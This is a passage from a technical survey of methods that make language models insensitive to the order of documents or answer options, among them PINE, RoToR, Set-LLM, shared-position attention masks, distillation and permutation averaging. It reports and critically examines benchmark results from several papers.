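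The rule also doesn't determine whether B or C comes first when their scores tie, meaning they are equally important to A. If a program leaves tied documents in their original sequence, the result depends on prompt order again. Exact ties would be rare with unlimited precision, but bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps fewer than three significant digits, so 0.1001 and 0.1002 become the same number. The scores also fall in a narrow range when attention ignores positions. Yoon and colleagues found that, as a result, 30 documents had only 17.3 distinct scores on average, a collision rate of 42.3%. Breaking ties by content, for example alphabetically, should restore the guarantee.

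### Parallel context windows

Instead of letting every document attend to every other, a method can block attention between documents. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (Ratner, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach to fit more text into models with short context limits. It splits the text into windows, blocks attention between them, and starts every window at the same position number. Only the question and the answer can attend to all windows. In the well example, reports A and B would both have positions 1 and 2, report C would have positions 1 to 4, and the question would have position 5.

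Invariance is easy to prove when each window holds one document, because no document's hidden states contain information from another document. If a window holds several documents, their order within it still matters.

The method works well when the windows hold independent examples. Ratner and colleagues used three windows of labelled examples for classification tasks with more than six classes. Average accuracy rose by 7.4 to 8.7 points in the three Jurassic-1 models, although the models also had three times as many examples. *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the method with a simpler one that runs the model on each window separately and takes a weighted sum of the predictions. On a banking dataset with 77 classes, LLaMA-7B scored 46.7% with parallel windows and 46.6% with the weighted sum. Results were similarly close on most other datasets.

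Parallel windows do worse when a model needs one document to interpret another. Ratner and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions each require two passages. Comparison questions might compare how many basketball teams two players have played for, and the model can extract each number separately. Bridge questions require an intermediate fact. For example, to find out when Radiohead's singer was born, the model must first learn that the singer is Thom Yorke. With a 17-billion-parameter model, parallel windows raised accuracy on comparison questions from 20.9% to 28.7% but lowered it on bridge questions from 27.1% to 24.0%. The hidden states for the passage about Yorke don't indicate that he is Radiohead's singer, so the model has to make the connection while it processes the question and writes the answer.

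Generation suffers for reasons beyond missing connections between facts. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues put worked examples of reasoning in the windows and asked the model to answer HotpotQA questions from memory. Each example was complete in itself, so separating them removed no facts. When three examples each had their own window, the accuracy of Vicuna-13B still fell from 23.0% to 3.3%. With 18 examples in three windows, it fell only from 24.6% to 22.8%. Faulty reasoning, including misread questions, accounted for 34% of errors with parallel windows and 16% without.

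Yang and colleagues suspect that the repeated positions disrupt the model's predictions. In ordinary training, a token never attends to several earlier tokens at the same distance. A classifier only has to predict a short label with repeated positions, but a model that writes out an answer must predict every token of the answer with them. Each new token also depends on the ones already written, so mistakes can accumulate.

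The damage also grows with the number of documents. Yoon and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B with parallel windows answered 12.2% of questions correctly over 10 documents and 2.0% over 30. The unmodified model answered about 53% correctly in both cases. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the method has no shared text before the windows, so Yoon and colleagues had to repeat the instructions in each one. But accuracy also fell in the same test, from 42.5% to 14.1%, with Set-Based Prompting, a 2024 method that also isolates documents.

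Isolation hurts performance much less when the model doesn't have to generate text. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) studied models that take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass. When they applied the same kind of mask and shared positions to a trained 1.7-billion-parameter model without retraining it, its order sensitivity disappeared and its average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. In this setup, the question comes before the options, so each option can attend to it, and the model can usually evaluate an option without comparing it to the others.

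### What PINE achieved in 2024

Wang and colleagues tested PINE mainly on Llama-3 and Qwen1.5, models from 2024. They report the largest benefit when a model judges which of two responses is better. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, where the responses solve maths and coding problems, they claim a consistent gain of 8 to 10 percentage points. The table gives accuracy when the better response is always first, always second, or randomly placed. The column of means is calculated from the first two.

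| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Mean of the two | Random placement | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
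| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

PINE gains between 8 and 10 points over random placement for four of the nine models, and between 0.8 and 11.7 points across all nine. But the random-placement baseline looks wrong. It should score about midway between the two fixed placements, yet for four models it scores below both. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps as large as the 9 points for Qwen1.5-32B, and the cause is unclear. Measured against the mean of the two fixed placements, PINE's average gain falls from about 7 points to about 3.5. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B, two of the models in the 8-to-10 range, it falls below 1 point. PINE probably does help on this task, but its gain over random placement may be about twice the real effect.

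On the full RewardBench, which also covers chat and safety, PINE changed scores by −1.1 to +5.1 points compared with random placement. Some chat and safety scores fell. Wang and colleagues inspected the errors and found that models with PINE sometimes solved the user's problem instead of comparing the two responses, or answered in the wrong format. These errors are signs that the altered attention slightly weakens a model's ability to follow instructions.

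PINE did better than the alternatives on the reasoning questions. With Llama-3-8B, parallel context windows scored 56.5%, a method that ran the model on both orders and combined the results scored 69.0%, and PINE scored 73.4%. With Qwen1.5-7B, the scores were 53.4%, 58.2% and 63.0%, in the same order. The combined method's score for Llama-3-8B is also below the 73.2% mean of the two fixed placements, so this comparison may have the same problem as the random baseline.

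Results on the other tasks were mixed:

- **Question answering.** Llama-3-70B answered questions from retrieved documents, only one of which held the answer. Compared with ordinary inference averaged over positions, PINE gained 1.2 points with 10 documents and lost 2.0 with 20. Wang and colleagues suggest that the importance scores become less reliable as documents are added.
- **Maths problems with reorderable conditions.** Accuracy rose by 12.6 points for Qwen1.5-7B and by 5.3 for Qwen1.5-110B.
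- **Generating molecules from a list of required properties.** PINE improved five of six measures.

On question answering, then, PINE protected against the worst orders but did not raise average accuracy. That protection probably matters less for newer models. When Li and colleagues tested eight models in 2026 with 20 English documents, the accuracy gap between positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model and at most 3.5 for the others. PINE would also prevent individual answers from changing when the documents are reordered, and the accuracy gap can miss such changes.

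PINE needs more computation as the number of documents grows. Sorting $k$ documents takes on the order of $k\log k$ steps, and PINE sorts them for each of the $n$ tokens in the text, which adds $O(nk\log k)$ operations. PINE also can't rotate each key once and store the result, as an ordinary implementation does, because a key's position depends on the query. In tests, PINE ran about 2 times slower when judging two responses and about 8 times slower when answering questions with 20 documents. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code, which still processed some steps in a loop, so the slowdown could be smaller in practice. Memory use rose little, and the 70-billion-parameter model still ran on the same three GPUs.

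### RoToR: one ordering for all queries

Yoon and colleagues argue that PINE's constantly changing positions put the model outside its training distribution. In training, a token has the same position for every query, head and layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so under PINE a single question token may use up to 1,024 different orderings of the same documents.

RoToR keeps PINE's two-way attention but sorts the documents only once, by a rule that doesn't depend on their order in the prompt. The simplest rule is alphabetical, applied to the documents' tokens. When a document supplies the queries, RoToR rotates this global order until that document is last. If the global order of the lab reports is A, B, C, the orders are:

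| Query | Order used |
|---|---|
| Report A | B, C, A |
| Report B | C, A, B |
| Report C | A, B, C |
| Question and answer | A, B, C |

Each document keeps the same neighbours in the cycle, and the question and answer tokens use a single fixed order in every head and layer, much as they would in an ordinary model. The invariance proof still holds when the fixed sorting rule replaces the importance scores. Two documents tie under this rule only if their texts are identical, and then swapping them changes nothing.

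The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows use retrieved documents without numbered labels, with results averaged over the position of the answer. The fourth row uses short facts from a knowledge graph, shuffled three times. The last row uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with results averaged over reorderings of the options.

| Task | Unmodified | PINE | RoToR, alphabetical |
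|---|---|---|---|
| 10 documents | 52.6% | 58.8% | 61.5% |
| 20 documents | 52.7% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| 30 documents | 52.8% | 54.3% | 59.2% |
| 30 facts | 49.5% | 51.8% | 52.8% |
| Four answer options | 65.5% | 63.6% | 62.8% |

RoToR's advantage over PINE grows with the number of documents, as one would expect if frequent re-sorting causes the harm. Reverse alphabetical order also beat PINE at all three sizes, although neither alphabetical rule is related to relevance. For this model, using one order consistently seems to matter more than putting the most relevant document closest. RoToR also had a slightly lower perplexity than PINE (6.65 against 6.91), meaning that the model assigned higher probability to the text it generated. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that RoToR's inputs are closer to the model's training inputs.

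RoToR does not always beat PINE. On Qwen1.5-4B with 30 documents, PINE averaged 46.4% and alphabetical RoToR averaged 44.7%. Sorting the documents by relevance with a separate small ranking model raised RoToR to 50.6%, so a good global order can still help. On MMLU, PINE was slightly ahead for two of the three models.

RoToR was generally more stable. Over the three shuffles of 30 facts, the standard deviation of Qwen1.5-4B's accuracy was 0.41 points for the unmodified model, 0.20 with PINE and 0.05 with RoToR. Some variation remained even without ties. With 20 documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.4% when the answer came first and between 59.6% and 59.8% when it came elsewhere. Rounding errors like those Cheng and colleagues found may be responsible.

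Labels cause more trouble for alphabetical RoToR than for PINE. If every document begins with a number, sorting alphabetically largely reproduces the prompt order. With numbered labels on 30 documents, RoToR's accuracy varied by 8.4 points across positions, more than the unmodified model's 7.2. The lettered options in MMLU raise the same problem, so MMLU results are a poor test of invariance.

RoToR is also faster than PINE, because it doesn't need a second set of attention scores or a new ordering for each query. When Yoon and colleagues ran both methods on the same hardware, RoToR took 10% less time with four answer options, 23% less with 10 documents and 43% less with 30 documents (about 6.5 hours instead of 11.6).

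Both methods accept only one block of reorderable items, with ordinary text before and after it, so they can't yet handle a conversation in which evidence and replies alternate. Both also lowered MMLU accuracy in all three models, by 1.9 to 4.3 points. Yoon and colleagues added a rule that can fall back on the unmodified model's answer. Some of the accuracy loss probably arises because the models were trained with ordinary causal attention, a mismatch that retraining could remove.

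## Can a model be retrained to use attention that ignores order?

PINE and RoToR apply new attention rules to weights trained with ordinary causal attention. The alternative is to change the attention and then continue training so the weights adapt to it. In the designs below, the attention rules guarantee invariance for any weights, so training only has to recover accuracy.

### Set-LLM

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) turns an ordinary decoder into an invariant one. It first removes the position encoding and the causal mask from the prompt, so the model treats the whole prompt as an unordered bag of words. It then uses new positions and a new mask to restore only the order information that matters.

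With the new positions, every item in a list starts at the same number. If a question takes up positions 0 to 5, each answer option starts at position 6, and ordinary numbering resumes after the options. The position numbers therefore preserve the order of words within each option but not the order of the options. The new mask blocks attention between tokens in different items of the same list and allows all other attention within the prompt. Tokens of the model's answer attend to the prompt and to earlier answer tokens, as usual.

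Shared positions are enough to make the model ignore the order of the items, but it could then mix up which words belong to which item. Suppose a prompt lists two facts, "north clean" and "south dirty", and each word is one token. "Clean" and "dirty" are both in second position. If every token can attend to every other, the model can't distinguish this list from "north dirty" and "south clean". With the mask, "north" can attend only to the word in its own item. Adding the mask raised the accuracy of Gemma 2B, a small open model, by 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points on four benchmarks.

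The proof of invariance follows the same layer-by-layer argument as PINE's. The hidden states of the options are equivariant, and those of the question and the answer are invariant. From the second layer on, an option can receive information about the others through the question, because the question can attend to every option and every option can attend to the question. This doesn't break the symmetry, because the route is the same for every option.

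Egressy and Stühmer tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark, once with ordinary attention and once with Set-LLM's. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For majority voting, they ran the model fine-tuned with ordinary attention on the reordered options and took its most frequent answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models. Set-LLM has only one column because its accuracy is the same in every order.

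| Model and benchmark | Ordinary, mean over orders | Ordinary, correct in every order | Majority vote | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, PIQA | 84.0 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2B, ARC-Challenge | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 2B, CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 2B, SIQA | 74.3 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PIQA | 86.9 | 81.7 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 74.2 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
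| Llama 3.2 3B, CommonsenseQA | 81.3 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SIQA | 77.5 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 80.3 |

Set-LLM had a higher mean accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and beat majority voting in 16. Voting over every order of four options takes 24 runs of the model, while Set-LLM takes one.

Some of this success depends on an extra stage of training before fine-tuning, in which both versions of each model trained on about 10,000 instruction-following examples. On ARC-Challenge, this stage raised the ordinary Gemma 2B's score by 1.1 points and Set-LLM's by 7.3. Without it, Set-LLM beat majority voting on only two of the four benchmarks. A model with the altered attention apparently needs some general training as well as training on the task.

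The intermediate versions of Gemma 2B also confirm that the causal mask carries order information in a pretrained model. After Egressy and Stühmer removed only the position encoding and fine-tuned the model, its mean accuracy was still 11 to 21 points higher than the share of questions it answered correctly in every order. They also propose Set-LLM for multi-document tasks and for models that judge other models' outputs, but the results above all come from multiple-choice questions.

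### Shared positions with blocked or two-way attention

*Positional Overload* (Kinder, Edman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler design called Set Encoding. It keeps the causal mask but also prevents tokens in one list item from attending to tokens in any other item. Suppose $n$ tokens come before the list and the longest item has $L$ tokens. Counting from zero, token $t$ of every item has position $n+t$, and the text after the list starts at position $n+L$. The model therefore processes each item as if it were the first in the list. Set Encoding resembles parallel context windows, except that all items can attend to a shared instruction or question placed before them.

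Cheng and colleagues adapted Set Encoding to models that read images and called the result SP-B (shared positions with blocked attention). They also introduced a variant, SP-V, in which every item can attend to every other. The table compares what else a token can attend to under each mask in a prompt with an instruction, three lab reports and a question.

| Token in | Set-LLM | Set Encoding and SP-B | SP-V |
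|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Whole prompt | Earlier instruction tokens | Earlier instruction tokens |
| Report A | Instruction, question, all of A | Instruction, earlier tokens of A | Instruction, earlier tokens of A, all of B and C |
| Question | Whole prompt | Instruction, all reports, earlier question tokens | Instruction, all reports, earlier question tokens |

SP-V combines two-way attention with shared positions, the combination that caused the confusion between "north clean" and "north dirty". It avoids complete confusion because attention within an item is still causal. "North" can attend to the second word of the other item but not the second word of its own. The mask therefore still shows which words belong together, though less directly than in PINE, where each report has its own range of positions.

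Kinder and colleagues tested Set Encoding on MMLU with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They listed the options as bullet points without letters and left out the 6.5% of questions whose options refer to each other or depend on their order, such as those with "All of the above" as the third of four options. Before fine-tuning, Set Encoding lowered accuracy by up to 10%. After fine-tuning on about 19,000 questions, the models did about equally well with and without it.

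They then repeated the fine-tuning on biased data in which the first option was always correct. The models with ordinary attention learned to choose the first option almost every time, and their accuracy fell to 25%, chance level for four options. The bias did not affect the accuracy of the models with Set Encoding, because a model that has no information about which option came first can't learn to prefer it.

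Cheng and colleagues tested the new attention on LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL before any training with it. The eight test settings involved reordering answer options, images or worked examples, or swapping the image with the question. With SP-B, the share of predictions that stayed the same across orders rose in all 24 combinations of model and setting, but mean accuracy fell in 18 of them.

SP-B's largest losses came from swapping the image and the question, because it prevents either from attending to the other. Mean accuracy fell by 6.5 to 23.5 points. SP-V beat SP-B in five of these six cases. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images, the unmodified Qwen scored 79.3%, SP-B 56.5% and SP-V 79.9%. The exception was LLaVA on the same questions, with 53.8% for the unmodified model, 38.8% for SP-B and 35.5% for SP-V.

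With SP-V for these swaps and SP-B elsewhere, mean accuracy over the 24 cases stays at about 63.3%. But this average includes a set of 153 questions that compare two books, on which Qwen gained 23 points and InternVL gained 27. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points over the 21 cases that don't use this set.

### Why rounding still lets order in

In exact arithmetic, SP-B gives the same answer for every input order. Cheng and colleagues used this design in their precision test. Because of rounding, LLaVA's predictions at 16 bits were identical on only 93.3% of questions, compared with 100% at 32 bits or with a fixed order of computation.

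The 16-bit format they used, bfloat16, stores eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1 and rounds after each step. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 257, which the format can't represent, so it rounds to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the program adds the two ones first, it gets 2 and then 258, so the total depends on the order of addition.

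An attention layer adds up one term per token, and reordering the items changes the order in which the terms are added. Because of rounding, this slightly changes the sum. These small differences carry through the layers and can change the model's answer when two options are nearly tied.

A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so the rounding errors are much smaller but don't disappear. The distance between LLaVA's answer distributions and their mean fell from 0.017 at 16 bits to 0.0000008 at 32 bits, which was too small to change any answer. Cheng and colleagues reduced the distance to exactly zero, even at 16 bits, by fixing the order of computation. They computed a hash (a number derived from the content) for each option, sorted the options by hash before each attention step, and restored the prompt order afterwards. The model then performs the same additions in the same order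 for every permutation.

Egressy and Stühmer ran into the same problem. They trained Set-LLM at 16 bits but evaluated it at 32 bits, where they saw no inconsistencies. They note that the higher precision slows the model down by a constant factor at run time.

### Distillation from the unmodified model

Cheng and colleagues use distillation to recover the accuracy that SP-B and SP-V lose. They train a copy of the model with the new attention (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of the unmodified model (the teacher).

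The teacher reads each training question once, with the options in their original order. It scores each option by the average log probability of the option's tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into a probability $p_j^T$ for each option $j$. The student computes its own probabilities $p_j^S$ in the same way, and training minimises

$$\ell=\sum_j p_j^T\log\frac{p_j^T}{p_j^S},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Training changes only LoRA matrices in the attention layers, on the projections that produce queries, keys, values and the attention output. These matrices apply the same transformation to every token, so they can't reintroduce order dependence. The correct answers do not enter the loss, although Cheng and colleagues used them to select questions and to decide when to stop training.

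The teacher has order bias, and the student is trained on the teacher's answers for only one order of the options per question. This probably does little harm, because the student has no access to the order and so can't learn a rule such as "prefer the first option". The teacher's order bias acts as noise in the student's training data, and this noise should partly average out over many questions if the position of the correct answer varies.

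Cheng and colleagues trained on about 1,600 questions and compared the result with majority voting over all orders using the unmodified model. They also compared it with supervised fine-tuning by Kinder and colleagues' method, using the same questions and the same shared-position attention. Each cell shows mean accuracy over orders, then the percentage of questions answered correctly in every order, both averaged over the eight settings.

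| Model | Unmodified | Majority vote | Supervised fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.1 / 44.3 | 56.9 / 56.9 | 54.5 / 54.0 | 56.4 / 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.4 / 56.6 | 67.2 / 67.2 | 68.8 / 67.9 | 72.4 / 71.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.3 / 58.9 | 65.8 / 65.8 | 66.3 / 65.0 | 69.7 / 69.2 |

Measured by accuracy in every order, distillation beat supervised fine-tuning by 1.95 points on LLaVA, 3.69 on Qwen and 4.20 on InternVL. It beat majority voting by 4.39 points on Qwen and 3.42 on InternVL but trailed it by 0.92 points on LLaVA.

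Distillation's lead over voting comes largely from the questions that compare two books. These have only two orders, so voting can be right at most on the questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in both orders, plus those on which its answer changes. For InternVL, that limit is 57.5%, while the distilled model scores 80.4%. Averaged over eight settings, this gap accounts for at least 2.9 points of InternVL's 3.42-point lead. The same calculation accounts for at least 2.5 of Qwen's 4.39 points. In the other settings, distillation and voting must be fairly close on average. Distillation's more dependable advantage is that it needs one run per question, while voting needs between 2 and 24.

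The book questions also inflate distillation's improvement in mean accuracy over the unmodified models, which was 2.9 points across all 24 cases but only about 0.4 across the 21 without those questions. Distillation therefore seems to bring the models with shared positions back to roughly their original average accuracy, with answers that rarely change with order. Accuracy did not fully recover in every case. When LLaVA described faces after four worked examples, its mean accuracy was 25.9% unmodified, 18.3% with SP-B and 17.7% after distillation.

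It is hard to say why distillation beat supervised fine-tuning, because the two differed in more than their training targets. Fine-tuning updated all the language model's weights and used a lower learning rate. It also processed 64 questions per update instead of 16, so it made about a quarter as many updates. Fine-tuning with LoRA and the same number of updates might come closer to distillation.

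Distillation transferred well to new kinds of input. Cheng and colleagues trained the SP-B student only on multiple-choice questions with the options in their original order, but it had higher accuracy in every order than the unmodified model in all 12 cases where they reordered images or worked examples.

### Ranking a list in one pass

*One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) applies the same attention rules to recommendation. Its method, InvariRank, gives a language model a user's 20 most recent interactions and a list of 25 films or books to rank. Each candidate can attend only to the shared text and to its own earlier tokens, and all candidates start at the same position. A candidate's score is the average log probability of its tokens, so the model scores all 25 in one pass.

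The candidates don't interact in the model, but they do in the training loss. For each pair in which candidate $i$ is more relevant than candidate $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij}=|\Delta\mathrm{nDCG}_{ij}|\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-\sigma(s_i-s_j)}\right),$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. The measure nDCG runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a ranking for placing relevant items near the top. The factor $\Delta\mathrm{nDCG}_{ij}$ is how much it would change if the two candidates swapped places, so the most consequential mistakes weigh most.

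Bito and colleagues compared InvariRank with fine-tuning that used the same scores and loss but standard attention. They measured stability by comparing the rankings from different input orders using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Data and model | Ordinary, nDCG of top 10 | InvariRank, nDCG of top 10 | Ordinary, $\tau$ | InvariRank, $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
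| Films, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.886 | 0.988 |
| Films, Mistral 7B | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.994 |
| Books, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.776 | 0.983 |
| Books, Mistral 7B | 0.462 | 0.417 | 0.741 | 0.985 |

In the last row, reordering the list reversed about 13% of all pairs of books under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.8% under InvariRank, but ranking quality was about 10% lower with InvariRank, the largest loss in the table. InvariRank's $\tau$ should be 1 in exact arithmetic. It is probably lower because of rounding, which can easily swap two candidates with nearly equal scores.

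Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, found no such loss with a very similar design. The models in this study choose one action from a list, such as "move north" or "wait". Amit fine-tuned each model both with ordinary attention and with blocked attention, and tested it on six orders per question.

| Model | Flip rate, ordinary | Flip rate, blocked | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, blocked |
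|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8.3% | 0.1% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.2% | 1.2% | 81.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |

On data unlike the training data, all three models' accuracy with blocked attention was within 0.8 points of their accuracy with ordinary attention, but their log loss was slightly worse. Amit trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

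Both studies also tested the two changes separately. In Amit's experiment with Gemma, blocking attention alone cut the flip rate from 8.3% to 3.8%, while sharing positions alone raised it to 12.2%. In Bito and colleagues' experiment, blocking attention alone gave a $\tau$ of 0.919, while sharing positions alone gave 0.539 and much poorer rankings. The poor results from sharing positions alone agree with what Cheng and colleagues found when they changed only positions in a model without retraining it, so training evidently doesn't solve the problem. Shared positions make it harder to tell which words belong to which candidate, and the causal mask still lets later candidates attend to earlier ones.

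Whether isolation reduces accuracy probably depends on how much the candidates reveal about each other. When no candidate can attend to another, each gets the score it would get if it were alone in the prompt. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, object that this removes the information a shared prompt was meant to supply. They compared scoring candidates in a shared prompt to scoring them one at a time. The shared prompt improved results when a question's answer was spread over several documents. It didn't help in judging whether a passage was relevant to a query, and it helped in ranking responses only on some collections. As with parallel context windows, isolation seems to reduce accuracy most when the model has to combine documents.

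### What the masks guarantee for exchangeable sequences

Related work trains transformers from scratch to predict the next observation in an exchangeable sequence, such as repeated measurements of an unknown quantity. Several of these models let all past observations attend to one another so that their order can't matter. Mittal, Li and colleagues show in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) that this design guarantees less than earlier work assumed.

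The mask ensures that the prediction for the next observation is the same for every order of the past ones:

$$P(y_{t+1}\mid y_{\pi(1)},\dots,y_{\pi(t)})=P(y_{t+1}\mid y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

Mittal and colleagues call this conditional permutation invariance. Exchangeability is a stronger condition, because it requires the whole sequence to have the same probability in every order. In their example of a model with only the weaker property, the first two observations are independent, and each is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. The probability that the third is 0 equals the average of the first two.

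Swapping the first two observations never changes the model's prediction for the third, but the model is still not exchangeable. It gives the sequence 1, 1, 0 a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/9, and the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/9. An exchangeable model would give the two sequences equal probability because they contain the same observations.

An exchangeable model's current prediction must also equal the average of its predictions after one more observation, weighted by the probability it gives each possible observation. The example violates this condition. After a first observation of 1, the model gives a 0 on the second draw a probability of 1/3, but its probability for a 0 on the third draw, averaged over the possible second observations, is 5/6. Bayesian updating rules out a predictable shift like this.

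Set-LLM, SP-B and PINE also guarantee only the weaker property. It makes the answer to a question about a fixed list of evidence independent of the list's order, but it doesn't ensure that a model's beliefs are consistent with one another as more evidence arrives.

Mittal and colleagues then tested whether the weaker property improves predictions. They trained small transformers on noisy samples from random smooth functions, with either a standard causal mask or one that lets all past observations attend to one another. The two models did about equally well on sequences no longer than those in training. On longer sequences, the causal model did about 10% better, and it needed up to 20% less training.

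The causal model also needed less computation. When a new observation arrives, a causal model can reuse the stored hidden states of all earlier ones. With two-way attention, each earlier observation can attend to the new one, so the model has to recompute everything, and predicting $T$ observations one after another takes on the order of $T^3$ operations instead of $T^2$. PINE and SP-V would have the same problem with evidence that arrives gradually, and so would Set-LLM, because its question and items attend to each other. SP-B would not, because a new item leaves the hidden states of the earlier items unchanged.

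These experiments used synthetic data and models trained from scratch, so they don't contradict the gains that Egressy and Stühmer report. A pretrained language model has already learned order biases from ordinary text, and a few thousand fine-tuning examples may not remove them. A small model trained only on exchangeable sequences has no such biases to unlearn, so it has less to gain from a mask that enforces invariance.

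## What does averaging answers over permuted inputs correct?

Averaging does not change the model's attention mechanism or weights. A program runs the model on several permutations of the same input and combines the outputs, so the method also works with commercial models that users can access only through an API. How the program combines the outputs depends on whether the model returns a ranking or a single answer.

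### Combining several rankings

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed permutation self-consistency for tasks in which a model sorts a list, such as search results by relevance. It has three steps:

1. Shuffle the list several times and put each shuffled version into the same prompt. Tang and colleagues used 20 shuffles.
2. Ask the model to rank each version.
3. Find the ranking that is closest to all of the model's rankings at once.

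The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items they put in opposite orders. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to the rankings being combined.

In an example from the same work, a model ranks three passages by how well they answer the query "what are shrews?". One passage defines shrews, one describes how they use their noses to find prey, and one is about cats that hunt them, so the correct ranking is definition, noses, cats. If the definition is in the middle of the list, the model might overlook it and output noses, cats, definition. If the other two passages trade places in the list, it might output definition, cats, noses. Suppose it ranks a third shuffle correctly. The table compares each possible ranking with these three outputs and counts the pairs of passages that are in opposite orders.

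| Possible ranking | Noses, cats, definition | Definition, cats, noses | Definition, noses, cats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, noses, cats | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Definition, cats, noses | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Noses, definition, cats | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Noses, cats, definition | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cats, definition, noses | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cats, noses, definition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The correct ranking has the smallest total, because each pair is in the right order in two of the three outputs. With longer lists, the Kemeny ranking can be right even when every output is wrong. If the correct order is A, B, C, D and each of three outputs swaps a different pair of neighbours, every pair is still in the right order in at least two outputs, so the method recovers A, B, C, D. In sorting tests, the combined ranking beat the best of the 20 individual runs by 1% to 12%.

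Tang and colleagues prove that the Kemeny ranking converges to the true ranking as the number of shuffles grows. They assume that the outputs are independent, that each output has a random set of items in the right relative order, and that the remaining items fall in random order. Each output then puts any given pair in the wrong order with probability at most $\tfrac12-\delta$ for some positive $\delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, the probability that most of $m$ outputs have the pair in the wrong order is at most $e^{-2m\delta^2}$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows.

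The assumptions exclude the errors that averaging can't correct. If a model orders a pair correctly in 60% of shuffles, the wrong order has a majority in about 13% of sets of 20 outputs. If the model orders the pair correctly in 40% of shuffles, the wrong order has a majority in about 76% of sets, and adding more shuffles makes that outcome more likely.

The gains in 2023 were large for weak models and smaller for strong ones. When models sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, the rank correlation with the correct order rose from 0.09 to 0.24 for LLaMA-2-7B, from 0.64 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4. When GPT-4 ranked 20 search results, its nDCG for the top ten rose from 0.732 to 0.769 on one test set and from 0.720 to 0.785 on another. RankVicuna, which was already trained on shuffled lists, gained only 0.4% on average.

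### Voting and averaging for single answers

If the model returns a single answer for each order, a program can take a majority vote over the orders. If it also returns probabilities, the program can average each answer's probability over the orders and choose the answer with the highest average. This second method uses the order-averaged predictor, though Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) call it majority voting as well in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*. The two methods can give different answers. If the probability of contamination is 0.55 in two orders and 0.10 in a third, the vote is two to one for contamination, but the mean probability is 0.40.

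Voting and averaging both correct the verdict of the faulty updater from the well example. With prior odds of 1 to 5, its verdict is wrong only when the unfavourable sample comes first. It favours contamination in the other two cases, so the majority vote is right. The mean probability of contamination is 0.613, which also gives the right verdict but is higher than the correct 0.545.

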